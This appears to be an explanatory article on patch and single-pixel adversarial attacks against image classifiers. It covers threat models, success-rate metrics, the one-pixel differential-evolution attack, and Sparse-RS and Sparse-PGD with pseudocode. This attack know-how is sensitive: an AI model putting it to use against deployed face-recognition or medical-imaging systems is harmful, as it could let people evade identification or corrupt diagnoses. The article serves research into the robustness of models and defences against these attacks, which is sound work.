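# Patch and single-pixel adversarial attacks on vision models

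## What are patch and single-pixel attacks?

Patch and single-pixel attacks make a computer vision model fail by altering a small part of an image. In a patch attack, the attacker replaces one connected region, often a square, with any content. In a single-pixel attack, the attacker changes the colour of one pixel. Both produce an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer. Most research on adversarial examples has dealt with dense attacks, which may change every pixel, but each by too little for a person to notice. Patch and single-pixel attacks change few pixels, but may change each of them as much as the image format allows.

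### From an image to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, are black-and-white pictures of 28×28 pixels. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) wrote each digit as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the intensity of each pixel. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Researchers in this field often use two colour collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually resize each photograph to 224×224 pixels, which turns it into 150,528 numbers.

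A classifier takes such a list of numbers and returns one score for each class. It computes the scores with a neural network, a chain of layers that multiply and add the numbers using weights set during training. The last step commonly converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. For a clearly written 7, Papernot and colleagues' network returned a probability of 0.99 for "7" and close to 0 for each of the other nine digits.

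The margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score. If a network gives a photograph of a cat 0.55 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", the margin is 0.25, and an attacker has to push it below zero. Anyone who has the network's weights can calculate how much a slight change in each input number would change each score. These rates of change, called the gradient, show which small changes to the image would lower the margin most.

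The best-known dense attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes the image in a single step. It uses the gradient to move every pixel value up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever direction raises the model's error. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that the network labels a gibbon after the change.

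### Counting the change

Whether a change is "small" depends on the ruler. Three are in common use, and each takes the difference between the altered image and the original:

- L0 counts how many entries differ.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every difference, add the squares, take the root.
- L∞ is the largest single difference.

Take a grey image of nine pixels with the rows (0.2, 0.2, 0.3), (0.2, 0.9, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). An attacker could alter it in any of these ways:

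| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract 0.03 at all nine pixels | 9 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Raise the top-left pixel from 0.2 to 1.0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Replace the top-right 2×2 block with (1.0, 0.0), (0.1, 1.0) | 4 | 1.36 | 0.80 |

An L∞ limit of 0.03 permits only the dense change, and an L0 limit of 1 permits only the single-pixel change. A model that withstands every change within one of these limits may therefore fail under another.

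In a k-pixel attack, the altered image x' may differ from the original x at no more than k pixels (an L0 limit). These pixels can be anywhere in the image and take any valid colour. With k = 1, this is the one-pixel attack. In colour images, it matters whether the limit counts pixels or colour values, because an attacker who may change 50 pixels controls up to 150 colour values. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022), a study of attacks that alter few pixels, treats the two limits as separate problems whose results are not directly comparable.

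The patch attack has a formula of its own, which *LaVAN* (2018), one of the early patch papers, uses in this form:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here p is the content of the patch and m is a mask, a grid of the same size as the image that holds 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. The multiplication works pixel by pixel, so the formula returns the patch where m is 1 and the original pixel where m is 0. In the nine-pixel example, the mask has the rows (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and the four values of the new block replace 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3.

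A patch replaces the pixels it covers, whereas a dense attack adds noise to the image. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), a paper on defending against patch attacks, makes the same distinction. The attacker does not need to know what the patch will cover, which makes it practical to use one patch on many pictures. Some methods fall between the two. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021) lets the mask take values between 0 and 1, so that the patch blends with the picture. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) confines the additive noise of dense attacks to a masked region, where the original content still shows through.

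A patch attack on n pixels is an n-pixel attack in which the pixels must form one region. On a single image, an attacker who can change any n pixels can therefore do everything a patch attacker can, and more. But a patch can be made as a sticker, which is far easier to place in front of a camera than 400 separate dots.

These attacks alter a small part of the image. One pixel is 0.098% of a 32×32 image, the size used in CIFAR-10. Fifty pixels are 0.1% of a 224×224 image, and a 20×20 patch covers 0.8% of it. *LaVAN* used 42×42 patches in 299×299 images, or about 2% of the area. A one-pixel result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about photographs of ordinary size, because one pixel is only 0.002% of a 224×224 image.

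### What the attacker knows, wants and can reach

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. The limits above cover only what the attacker may change.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Each evaluation of the model on a candidate image is called a query, and Croce and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image for most of their untargeted attacks. Some black-box systems return a score for every class, which the attacker can use to judge whether a candidate came closer to success, while others return only a label. An attacker who cannot query the model at all may still build the altered image on a similar model and hope that it also fools the target. Partial knowledge of the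 target helps. In tests of five face-recognition systems, *FaceSec* (2021) found that knowing the architecture mattered much more for black-box attacks than knowing the training data.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong answer. Targeted attacks are harder because, with 1,000 classes, only one of the 999 wrong labels will do. Yuan and colleagues explain that in face recognition, an untargeted attack is called "dodging", where a person wants the system to take them for anyone else, and a targeted attack is called "impersonation", where they want it to take them for a particular authorised user.

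An attack may also be image-specific or universal. In an image-specific attack, the attacker fits the change to one picture and can exploit its weak points. A universal attack uses a single perturbation on many pictures, including ones taken after the perturbation was made. Making the perturbation takes effort, but it can then be reused without further work and shared with other people.

Finally, the change has to reach the model. In digital delivery, the attacker edits the pixel values directly. In physical delivery, the attacker alters something in the scene, and a camera photographs it at an angle, distance and brightness that the attacker may not control. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the first real-world demonstration, in 2016, in which they printed altered images and photographed them, and the classifier still erred. Accounts differ on how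 well dense noise survives being photographed. *Local Gradients Smoothing* holds that it loses its effect under changed angles and lighting, while Yuan and colleagues report that noise made in one step still worked after being photographed but noise refined over many steps did not. Dense attacks therefore do not always fail in front of a camera, and the method of making the noise evidently matters.

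### Success rate and robust accuracy

Papers report results in two ways that are easy to confuse. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

Imagine ten test images. A model labels eight of them correctly and gets two wrong before anyone attacks it. An untargeted attack then changes the answer on two of the eight. Over the eight images where there was something to break, the success rate is 2/8, or 25%. If the researchers also count the two old mistakes as successes, the rate becomes 4/10, or 40%, for the same attack on the same model. Robust accuracy is 6/10, or 60%. When the success rate covers only the images that the model first got right, the two measures fit together:

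robust accuracy = accuracy without attack × (1 − success rate), here 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6

A poor model can also have a low attack success rate. Suppose a second model labels five of the ten images correctly and the attack causes it to mislabel one of those five. The attack's success rate is 20%, lower than the 25% against the first model, but the second model labels only four images correctly under attack, compared with six for the first.

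The gap appears in published figures too. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) attacked a network trained on STL-10, a set of 96×96 photographs, and raised its error rate from 35.47% to 52.65%. The attack succeeded on only about 27% of the images that the network had originally classified correctly. In their single-pixel tests, they left out images that the network already misclassified, because every pixel in such an image would count as a successful attack even if unchanged. Croce and colleagues use both conventions, calculating success rates over initially correct images and "robust error", the complement of robust accuracy, over all images.

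### Origins

Papernot and colleagues used gradients to choose a small number of pixels to change. For each pixel of an MNIST digit, they calculated how changing it would affect all ten class scores, then combined the results into a saliency map that ranks pixels by their usefulness to the attacker. Their algorithm chose the pair of pixels that best raised the target digit's score while lowering the total of the others. It set both to full intensity and repeated this until the network returned the target or the changes reached 14.5% of the image. It succeeded in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts, changing an average of 32 of the 784 pixels in each success. The changes were visible, but participants in an online test still named about 90% of the altered digits correctly when less than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% of unaltered digits.

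*Accessorize to a Crime* (October 2016), by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, confined the change to a pair of eyeglasses. The attacker could alter only objects that the camera would capture, not the image itself, as the group's later paper *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) explains. The glasses could make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for a chosen person. Like a patch, they were a physical object that made large changes to one limited region. However, they were not universal, because the researchers designed each pair for one wearer's face and a fixed orientation.

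Two months later Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tested whether changing one pixel could be enough. They picked pixels at random, overwrote them one at a time with a value of chosen strength, and checked whether the model's label changed. On CIFAR-10, at the greatest strength, almost 80% of the pixels they tried changed the label. They noted that the strong values could fall outside the valid range, so the altered image might be one that no camera or file could produce. Weaker changes sometimes worked too, and in one example changing a single pixel made the model label an automobile as a truck. For ImageNet they changed random sets of 50 pixels at a time. They then devised a search that kept all colours valid, and on CIFAR-10 its successful attacks changed roughly 3% to 4% of the pixels, or about 30 to 40 of the 1,024.

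This left open how often changing one pixel to an ordinary colour would be enough to change a label. Su, Vargas and Sakurai took up that question in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* in October 2017. The earliest work they knew of that had changed a label with one pixel was Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's, and they objected that it had not measured the effect systematically. That is fair for valid colours but otherwise a little harsh, because the earlier paper did report counts. In December 2017, Brown, Mané and colleagues presented a printable patch that was universal and targeted in *Adversarial Patch*, and *LaVAN* followed in January 2018 with smaller patches for digital images.

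## Can changing one pixel change a classifier's answer?

Changing one pixel can change a classifier's answer for some images and some networks. Su and colleagues recoloured one pixel in CIFAR-10 images that their networks had classified correctly, and this changed the label of 23% to 35% of them. On larger photographs, the rate in published tests was between 7% and 16%. The higher figure in Su and colleagues' abstract, 68.36%, is an average over three networks on an easier set of images.

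### How the search works

This black-box attack relies on the probability the network returns for each class. A candidate attack consists of five numbers (x, y, R, G, B), which give the pixel's column and row and its new red, green and blue values. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, each of which can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are roughly 17 billion candidates.

Su and colleagues searched them with differential evolution, a general-purpose method that Storn and Price published in 1997. It improves a whole population of candidates at once:

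1. Draw 400 candidates at random. Positions are spread evenly over the image, and colour values follow a bell curve centred on 128, the middle of the range from 0 to 255.
2. For each of the 400, make a "child" by combining three randomly chosen candidates.
3. Apply each child to the original image and query the network. In a targeted attack, a child scores better the higher the probability of the target class. In the untargeted attack on ImageNet, it scores better the lower the probability of the true class.
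4. Compare each child with the one parent that has the same number in the list, and keep whichever scores better.
5. Repeat from step 2 for at most 100 generations. The search stops early if the target class passes 50% (in the targeted attacks) or the true class drops below 5% (on ImageNet).

The standard formula for a child is

child = a + F·(b − c)

where a, b and c are the three candidates and F sets the length of the step. Su and colleagues used F = 0.5. Take these three:

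| | x | y | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| b | 18 | 9 | 250 | 130 | 60 |
| c | 10 | 15 | 150 | 30 | 100 |
| b − c | 8 | −6 | 100 | 100 | −40 |
| child | 16 | 17 | 250 | 90 | 70 |

Suppose this is child number 57 in an untargeted attack on a picture of a cat. If parent 57 leaves the classifier's confidence in "cat" at 0.61 and the child lowers it to 0.48, the child replaces the parent. If the child leaves it at 0.70 instead, the parent stays.

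The plus sign between b and c in Su and colleagues' formula is almost certainly a misprint. A follow-up paper, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), has the same plus sign but describes the step in words as a difference between two candidates. With a plus, the child in the example would have a red value of 400, above the maximum of 255. The children's average position would also be twice that of their parents, so the population would soon move outside the image.

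Using a difference lets the step length adjust automatically. At first the candidates are spread across the image, so b and c are far apart and children land far from a. Once the surviving candidates cluster around a few weak spots, the differences shrink and the search makes finer adjustments. Each child competes with only one parent, so a single good candidate cannot quickly take over the population.

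### Success rates on small images

The main experiment used three convolutional networks (AllConv, Network in Network and VGG16), which detect patterns by sliding small filters across the image. Their accuracy was 85% to 88%. For each network, Su and colleagues drew 500 images from the version of the CIFAR-10 test set on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. That version has 300,000 images, many of which are rotated, clipped or blurred, or contain stray bad pixels. Su's team ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for every wrong class, and counted an untargeted attack as successful if at least one of the nine worked.

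| Network | Kaggle images, differential evolution | Kaggle images, random pixels | Original CIFAR-10, correctly classified images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

Targeted attacks on the Kaggle images succeeded 17% to 23% of the time, and the average image could be pushed into about two wrong classes. Some wrong classes were much easier to reach than others, with cats often classified as dogs but hardly ever as automobiles. One picture of a dog could be pushed into each of the nine other classes, with a different pixel change for each.

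The Kaggle runs also included images that the networks had already misclassified. Su and colleagues treated the network's original prediction as the true label, so a misclassified image did not automatically count as a success. An attack on such an image counted as a success if it changed the label, even to the correct one.

On the original CIFAR-10 test set, Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, and the success rates fell by half or more. Leaving out the misclassified images cannot explain the whole drop. If 13% of the Kaggle images were misclassified, in line with AllConv's reported accuracy, and the attack succeeded on all of them, it would still have succeeded on about 64% of the rest, compared with 22.6% on the original set. Most of the gap must come from the altered images in the Kaggle set, on which the networks were probably less confident, or from small changes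 made to the networks between the two experiments. The hardest network to fool also changed, from VGG16 on the Kaggle images to AllConv on the original ones.

The rates on the original set are the better guide to how often one pixel is enough, and a later test gave similar results. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) ran the attack with the same settings on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, ignoring any that the network had misclassified. It succeeded on 1,638 images (33%) with ResNet, a very deep network, and on 2,934 (59%) with the much older and smaller LeNet. Vargas and Su had both worked on the original paper, so this was not an independent replication.

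The random-pixel column in the table is a control. Su and colleagues gave a random pixel a random colour, repeated this 100 times per image, and counted a success if any attempt changed the label. Differential evolution succeeded more often on all three networks, with by far the largest lead on VGG16. It is less clear how much of this lead came from the method itself. They report 80,000 evaluations for both searches, but 100 attempts would need only 100, and 400 candidates over 100 generations would need 40,000. If the random search did stop after 100 attempts, differential evolution had more than a hundred times as many evaluations, averaging 12,400 to 20,000. A fair control would have given both methods the same number. Still, 100 random attempts changed AllConv's label for half of the Kaggle images, which suggests that many of those images had a small margin.

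Successful attacks on these networks changed each colour value of the chosen pixel by an average of 123 to 145 out of a possible 255, so a viewer who looked closely could often spot the pixel.

### Larger photographs

For ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an early network with 57% accuracy, on 150 randomly selected images of 227×227 pixels. They kept the same population and number of generations, although there were 50 times as many positions to search. The attack succeeded on 16.04% of the images and used 25,600 evaluations on average. The new label had an average probability of only 22.91%, partly because the search was designed to lower the true class's probability without favouring any particular replacement.

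The paper does not state whether the 150 images included ones that AlexNet already misclassified. It cannot have counted those as automatic successes, because AlexNet's errors alone would have put the success rate near 43%. But if the attack was run on all 150 images and success meant changing a correct label to a wrong one, the success rate among initially correct images would be about 28%.

The number of images behind the 16.04% figure is also uncertain. Of 150 images, 24 would be 16.00% and 25 would be 16.67%, so no whole number of images gives 16.04%. The Kaggle rates don't fit whole numbers out of 500 either, whereas the rates on original CIFAR-10 do (113, 176 and 157 images). Even if 150 is the right count, the sample is small enough that chance alone could move the result by about six percentage points in either direction.

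An independent test has since supported the figure. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025) reran differential evolution on 1,000 random ImageNet images, using a public software library. They also tried consensus-based optimization, in which all candidates move towards a weighted average that favours the better ones.

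| Network | Query limit | Differential evolution | Consensus-based optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40,000 | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| VGG-16-BN | 10,000 | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 10,000 | 7.1% | 7.5% |

The two searches work differently but reached nearly the same success rates, which suggests, but does not prove, that they found most of the images vulnerable to this attack. Other searches did much worse. Natural evolution strategies, a method often used for dense black-box attacks, succeeded on no more than 3.1% of images. When differential evolution succeeded, it usually did so early, with a median of 785 queries on AlexNet and fewer on the other two networks. The other searches' lower query limit therefore probably explains only part of their lower success rates.

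Roith and colleagues do not specify how they treated misclassified images either. They point out that any change of label counts as a success, even a mild one. In one of their examples, changing two pixels switched a picture's label from "cup" to "consommé", but the network had given "cup" a probability of only 27.1% before the attack. With 1,000 classes, many of them close in meaning, a small change in the network's probabilities is enough to put a different label first for some photographs.

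### Trying every pixel

With only one pixel to change, an attacker could do without a clever search. Setting each of the pixel's colour values to either 0 or 255 gives eight extreme colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan. Trying all eight at every pixel takes

- 8 × 32 × 32 = 8,192 evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image
- 8 × 227 × 227 = 412,232 evaluations for a photograph of the size used with AlexNet.

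For CIFAR-10, this is fewer than the 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations that differential evolution used on average. The scan also covers all nine wrong classes at once, because each query returns the probabilities of all ten classes. Su and colleagues ran a separate search for each target. For the larger photograph, the scan needs about ten times the limit of 40,000, so a search that samples the image makes more sense. Roith and colleagues made the same comparison for 224×224 images with two values per colour channel. They note that trying every combination would be better beyond about 401,000 queries.

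A scan can prove that an image is vulnerable by finding a working pixel, but it can't prove that an image is safe, because it tries only eight of the 16.8 million colours at each position. A network's scores need not rise or fall steadily as a colour value increases, so the margin could be positive with red at 0 and at 255 but negative with red at 130, and the scan would miss it. Trying every colour at every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image would take about 17.2 billion evaluations, or 20 days at 10,000 evaluations per second. A 227×227 photograph would take more than two and a half years at the same rate.

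### Five pixels with smaller colour changes

Allowing a few more pixels makes the attack much stronger. In the original paper, changing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate on AllConv from 68.7% to 86.5% on the Kaggle images.

In the 2018 follow-up, Su and colleagues used five pixels and tried to make the change harder to see. Each candidate now held 25 numbers, five for each pixel, and its score combined two aims:

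score = 0.25·P + 0.75·C

Here P is the probability of the true class and C measures how much the colours change. The search looked for the smallest total, so it rejected candidates that fooled the network only by using glaring colours. The attack succeeded on 72.3% of images with AllConv, 78.2% with Network in Network and 61.3% with VGG16. On average it changed each colour value by 15 to 25 steps, compared with well over 100 in the one-pixel attack. On AlexNet it succeeded on up to 31.9% of 250 photographs, about twice the one-pixel rate. These figures include images that the networks had misclassified before the attack, and the searches typically used all 40,000 evaluations.

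The follow-up also tested whether the settings of differential evolution matter. Increasing F from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the success rate on AllConv only from 70.6% to 72.0%, but it also raised the average colour change from 20 to 26 steps. Su and colleagues also varied the rate of crossover, an optional step in which a child takes some of its parent's values. They had left this step out of the one-pixel attack. Letting children inherit positions or colours more often did not help. They concluded that a successful change depends on a particular colour at a particular place, but the differences are too small to show this, since one percentage point is only five of the 500 images. Vargas and Su offer stronger evidence. When they moved a successful one-pixel change to a random position in the same image, it worked in only 3.1% of cases with ResNet and 4.9% with LeNet.

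### Medical images and newer networks

Other researchers have tried the attack on medical images. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies from a search that ran to February 2026. One attacked a public IBM model built to detect dividing cells in images of breast tumour tissue. Pathologists count these cells to judge how fast a tumour is growing. Changing one pixel lowered the model's confidence that a cell was dividing from 0.96 to 0.10. Making the model mistake normal tissue for a dividing cell was harder.

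Morshed and colleagues report a 91% success rate for attacks on these tissue images, but it is unclear what the number measures, because they describe it once as the share of dividing cells that the model relabelled as normal and once as success in lowering the model's confidence. The images were only 64×64 pixels, so the result is weak evidence about full-size scans. Another study in the review used MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, and found greyscale images more resistant than colour ones. This is plausible because an attacker controls only one number per pixel in a greyscale image. The researchers also considered pixels altered accidentally by hardware faults.

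Several later studies looked for more efficient searches. According to the review, a method called OPPSLA, which uses automatically generated programs to guide the search, needed about a third of the queries of earlier methods. Another, RISOPA, ran up to 57 times faster than differential evolution. Morshed and colleagues decline to rank the methods because the studies used different networks, images and rules for counting success. However, their own summary gives the 68% rate as a CIFAR-10 result without mentioning that it came from Kaggle's altered images.

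Nobody appears to have published a systematic one-pixel success rate for a current vision model. AlexNet, VGG16, Inception-v3 and ResNet all date from 2016 or earlier. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut the image into tiles and compare them with one another. Morshed and colleagues found virtually no standardised one-pixel results for transformers or for the image-processing part of CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. They warn against concluding from this gap that newer networks are safer or more vulnerable. A scan with the eight extreme colours would give a first estimate with little computation, at least for small images.

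## How do attacks find a handful of pixels to change?

An attacker who may change several pixels has to decide which pixels to change and what colour to give each one. With a single pixel, an attacker can try every position. With 20 pixels, there are too many combinations to try. A 32×32 image contains about 5×10⁴¹ different sets of 20 pixels, and there are about 10¹⁸ ways to colour each set even if only the eight extreme colours are allowed. Every practical attack therefore tries a tiny fraction of the combinations, and the methods differ in how they choose which ones to try. The best attacks now fool normally trained networks on almost every image by changing 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 or 100 pixels on ImageNet.

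### Why the gradient is a poor guide

Dense attacks follow the gradient, which predicts the effect of small changes well. A k-pixel attack makes large changes. Suppose a pixel's red value is 0.2 and the margin falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit of red. The predicted fall for a change of size v is then 0.5·v, but the rate itself shifts as the red value moves. If it can shift by up to 2 per unit of red, the prediction can be wrong by up to v²:

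| Change in red | Predicted fall in the margin | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.0009 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The error is at most 6% of the prediction for the small change. For the full change, the margin could fall by as much as 1.04 or rise by as much as 0.24, so even the direction is uncertain.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which introduces an attack called gradient-guided random search (GRS), proves a limit on the error in using the gradient to predict the effect of changing pixels. For a single pixel, the error is at most λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. In the paper's experiments, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding one more pixel to an attack was −0.09 on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network and −0.21 on a normally trained ImageNet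 network. These measurements come from images that had already withstood nearly 1,000 search steps, so they represent hard images better than typical ones.

### Greedy choice and projection

Papernot and colleagues' saliency-map attack, usually called JSMA, is greedy: it never reverts a pair of pixels once it has changed them. It also needs a separate gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes. Croce and colleagues therefore tested a simpler version on ImageNet that uses one gradient and changes one pixel at a time. With 50 pixels, it fooled the two networks on only about 22% to 24% of the photographs they had classified correctly.

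A black-box version of this attack did better, breaking 29% to 34%, even though it had to estimate the gradient from queries. This is probably because it tried a new set of 50 pixels after every ten queries, whereas the white-box version followed a single path to the end. GreedyPixel, a recent greedy method, has a weakness similar to that of the white-box version, because it ranks the pixels once on the original image and never revises the order. In the GRS tests on CIFAR-10 with five pixels, the robust accuracy (the share of images left unbroken) was 61.1% under GreedyPixel, compared with about 6% under the best attacks.

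At each step, Croce and Hein's PGD0, from 2019, follows the gradient as a dense attack would, then projects the result back onto the pixel limit by keeping the k pixels with the largest changes and restoring the rest. A pixel can therefore drop out of the set and return later. On the same ImageNet networks, PGD0 made the networks misclassify about 76% to 83% of the photographs they had initially classified correctly, far more than greedy selection did.

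The projection is also the weak point, as Zhong and Liu explain in *Sparse-PGD* (2024). The set of allowed images is not convex, so an image halfway between two allowed images may not be allowed. If two images each have a different 20 pixels changed, the image halfway between them has 40 changed. Projection then discards much of the step, and PGD0 often gets stuck.

PGD0's results also depend heavily on its settings, so a weak result in a comparison can reflect those settings as much as the attack's basic idea. When Croce and colleagues tuned the step size and ran 2,000 steps, PGD0 left 18.8% of photographs unbroken on ResNet-50 with a limit of 50 pixels. In the GRS tests, which used a step size about one sixteenth as large and restarted the attack every 100 steps, it left 48.2% unbroken on a ResNet-50 with the same pixel limit.

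### Smoothing the pixel count

Another difficulty is that the number of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. Some attacks replace the count with a smooth function, an approach called relaxation. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, build on this standard formula:

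smoothed count = Σ (1 − exp(−d²/(2σ²)))

Here d is the change to one value and σ sets the amount of smoothing. If two values change, one by 0.8 and the other by 0.03, the formula gives 0.98 with σ = 0.3, because the smaller change adds almost nothing. With σ = 0.01 it gives 1.99, close to the true count of 2. Lowering σ therefore makes the function more accurate but harder to minimize by gradient descent.

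SparseFool (2019) uses a different relaxation. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the image and looks for a change with a small L1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences. Minimising that sum tends to concentrate the change in a few values. σ-zero (2025) minimises a smooth substitute for the L0 count.

Both methods look for the smallest change that works rather than the best use of a fixed number of pixels, so tests with a fixed limit put them at a disadvantage. σ-zero also minimises the number of changed colour values, not changed pixels. In the GRS tests on normally trained networks, it failed on 26.7% of CIFAR-10 images at five pixels, but on only 5.7% of ImageNet images at 50 pixels, close to the best attacks.

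Relaxation can even outperform random search when the limit applies to colour values. Croce and colleagues tested a relaxation method called PDPGD in targeted attacks limited to 150 colour values. It succeeded on 92.8% of images with VGG and 94.2% with ResNet, compared with 90.8% and 80.0% for their own random search. Heshmati and colleagues report 100% success for their attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it has no fixed limit on the number of changed pixels, so we can infer little from that figure about what an attacker could do with 50 pixels.

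### Random search

CornerSearch, Croce and Hein's other attack from 2019, extends the one-pixel scan. It tries eight extreme colours at each pixel, ranks the results, and then tests combinations of the most promising changes. The scan alone takes 401,408 queries for a 224×224 photograph, and Croce and colleagues allowed about 200,000 more for the combinations.

Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, skips the ranking and uses no gradients:

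```
Choose k random pixels and give each a random extreme colour.
Query the model and record the margin.
Repeat until the margin is negative or the queries run out:
    Restore the original colours of q randomly chosen changed pixels.
    Give q randomly chosen unchanged pixels random extreme colours.
    Query the model on the new image.
    If the margin has fallen, keep the new image and record its margin.
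    Otherwise, go back to the previous image.
```

The number of pixels swapped at a time, q, shrinks as the search goes on. With 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, the search swaps about eight pixels at a time at first, four after 50 queries, and one from query 4,000 onwards. Large swaps help it find a promising set quickly, and single swaps then refine that set. A targeted attack works the same way but tracks a loss for the target class instead of the margin.

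Croce and colleagues compared the attacks on 500 ImageNet photographs, or 100 for CornerSearch because of its cost. The table shows robust error with 50 changed pixels:

| Attack | What it uses | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, simplified | gradients | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| CornerSearch | 600,000 queries | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD0 | gradients | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Sparse-RS | 10,000 queries | 98.2% | 95.8% |

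Robust error includes photographs that the networks misclassified from the start, about 24% for VGG and 22% for ResNet. Sparse-RS succeeded on 97.6% of the remaining photographs for VGG and 94.6% for ResNet, with medians of 88 and 150 queries. When it could change 150 pixels, it succeeded on every photograph, and the medians fell to 25 and 49 queries. So many sets of 150 pixels work that a few dozen random attempts are often enough.

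Targeted attacks needed many more queries. With 150 pixels and a randomly chosen target class, Sparse-RS succeeded on 98.2% of images with VGG, using a median of 4,914 queries, and on 95.6% with ResNet, using a median of 6,960. CornerSearch succeeded on 3% with VGG and 2% with ResNet.

Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, beat attacks that had full access to the network. A white-box attacker can in principle do anything a black-box attacker can, so this shows that the white-box methods of the time made poor use of their gradients.

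### Why it helps to keep only improvements

The main strength of Sparse-RS is its acceptance rule. An example in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows how much the rule matters. An attacker may change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Fifty of the pixels are "helpful", but the attacker doesn't know which. Each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, and the attack succeeds once 10 of them are among the 20 changed.

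A search that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements makes progress when it drops an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one. With j helpful pixels already in the set, the chance of this is

(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004

The chance that a step brings an improvement is 50/1,004 at the start, so the first improvement takes about 20 steps on average. Once the set contains nine helpful pixels, the last improvement takes about 45 steps, because fewer helpful pixels remain to be found and a step is more likely to remove one already in the set. The ten improvements together take about 300 steps.

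Now suppose the search accepts every step and has no information about which pixels help. It can't build on earlier progress, so it has to hit 10 helpful pixels at once. The probability of this for any one set is at most

C(20, 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4×10⁻⁸

where C(20, 10) = 184,756 is the number of ways to choose which 10 of the 20 are helpful. Such a search succeeds at most about once in 7×10⁷ steps.

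The example assumes that the effects of different pixels add up. In the GRS measurements, the effect of a swap closely matched the sum of the effects of its two halves, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. This supports the assumption for one swap at a time, but not for 20 pixels chosen together. The second search is also a worst case, because a real gradient usually carries some information.

### Learning the positions and the colours

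Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD is a white-box attack that treats positions and colours as two separate things to learn. It writes the change to the image as p·m, where p holds a colour change for every pixel and the mask m holds 1 for the k pixels in use and 0 elsewhere. The mask comes from a list of scores s, one per pixel. Each iteration makes three updates:

1. p ← clip(p + α·sign(g_p))
2. s ← s + β·g_s/‖g_s‖
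3. m ← 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores, 0 for all others

Here g_p and g_s are the gradients of the model's error with respect to p and s, and α and β are step sizes. The first update is the same as in a dense attack, and "clip" keeps every colour valid. The second raises the scores of pixels that seem to increase the error. The third enforces the limit.

Suppose k = 2 and four pixels have the scores 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.5. The mask selects the first two. If an update changes the scores to 1.1, 0.3, 0.5 and −0.4, the third pixel replaces the second. A smaller update could leave the order, and therefore the mask, unchanged. Because the mask doesn't respond to such small changes, the gradient of s would be useless, so Sparse-PGD calculates it as if each pixel's mask value varied smoothly with its score. If the mask stays the same for three iterations in a row and the attack has not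 succeeded, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores.

Zhong and Liu use two versions of the first update, and neither is always better. The "projected" version adjusts only the colours of pixels currently in the mask, which improves that set. The "unprojected" version adjusts the stored colours of all pixels, so a pixel that enters the mask later already has a promising colour.

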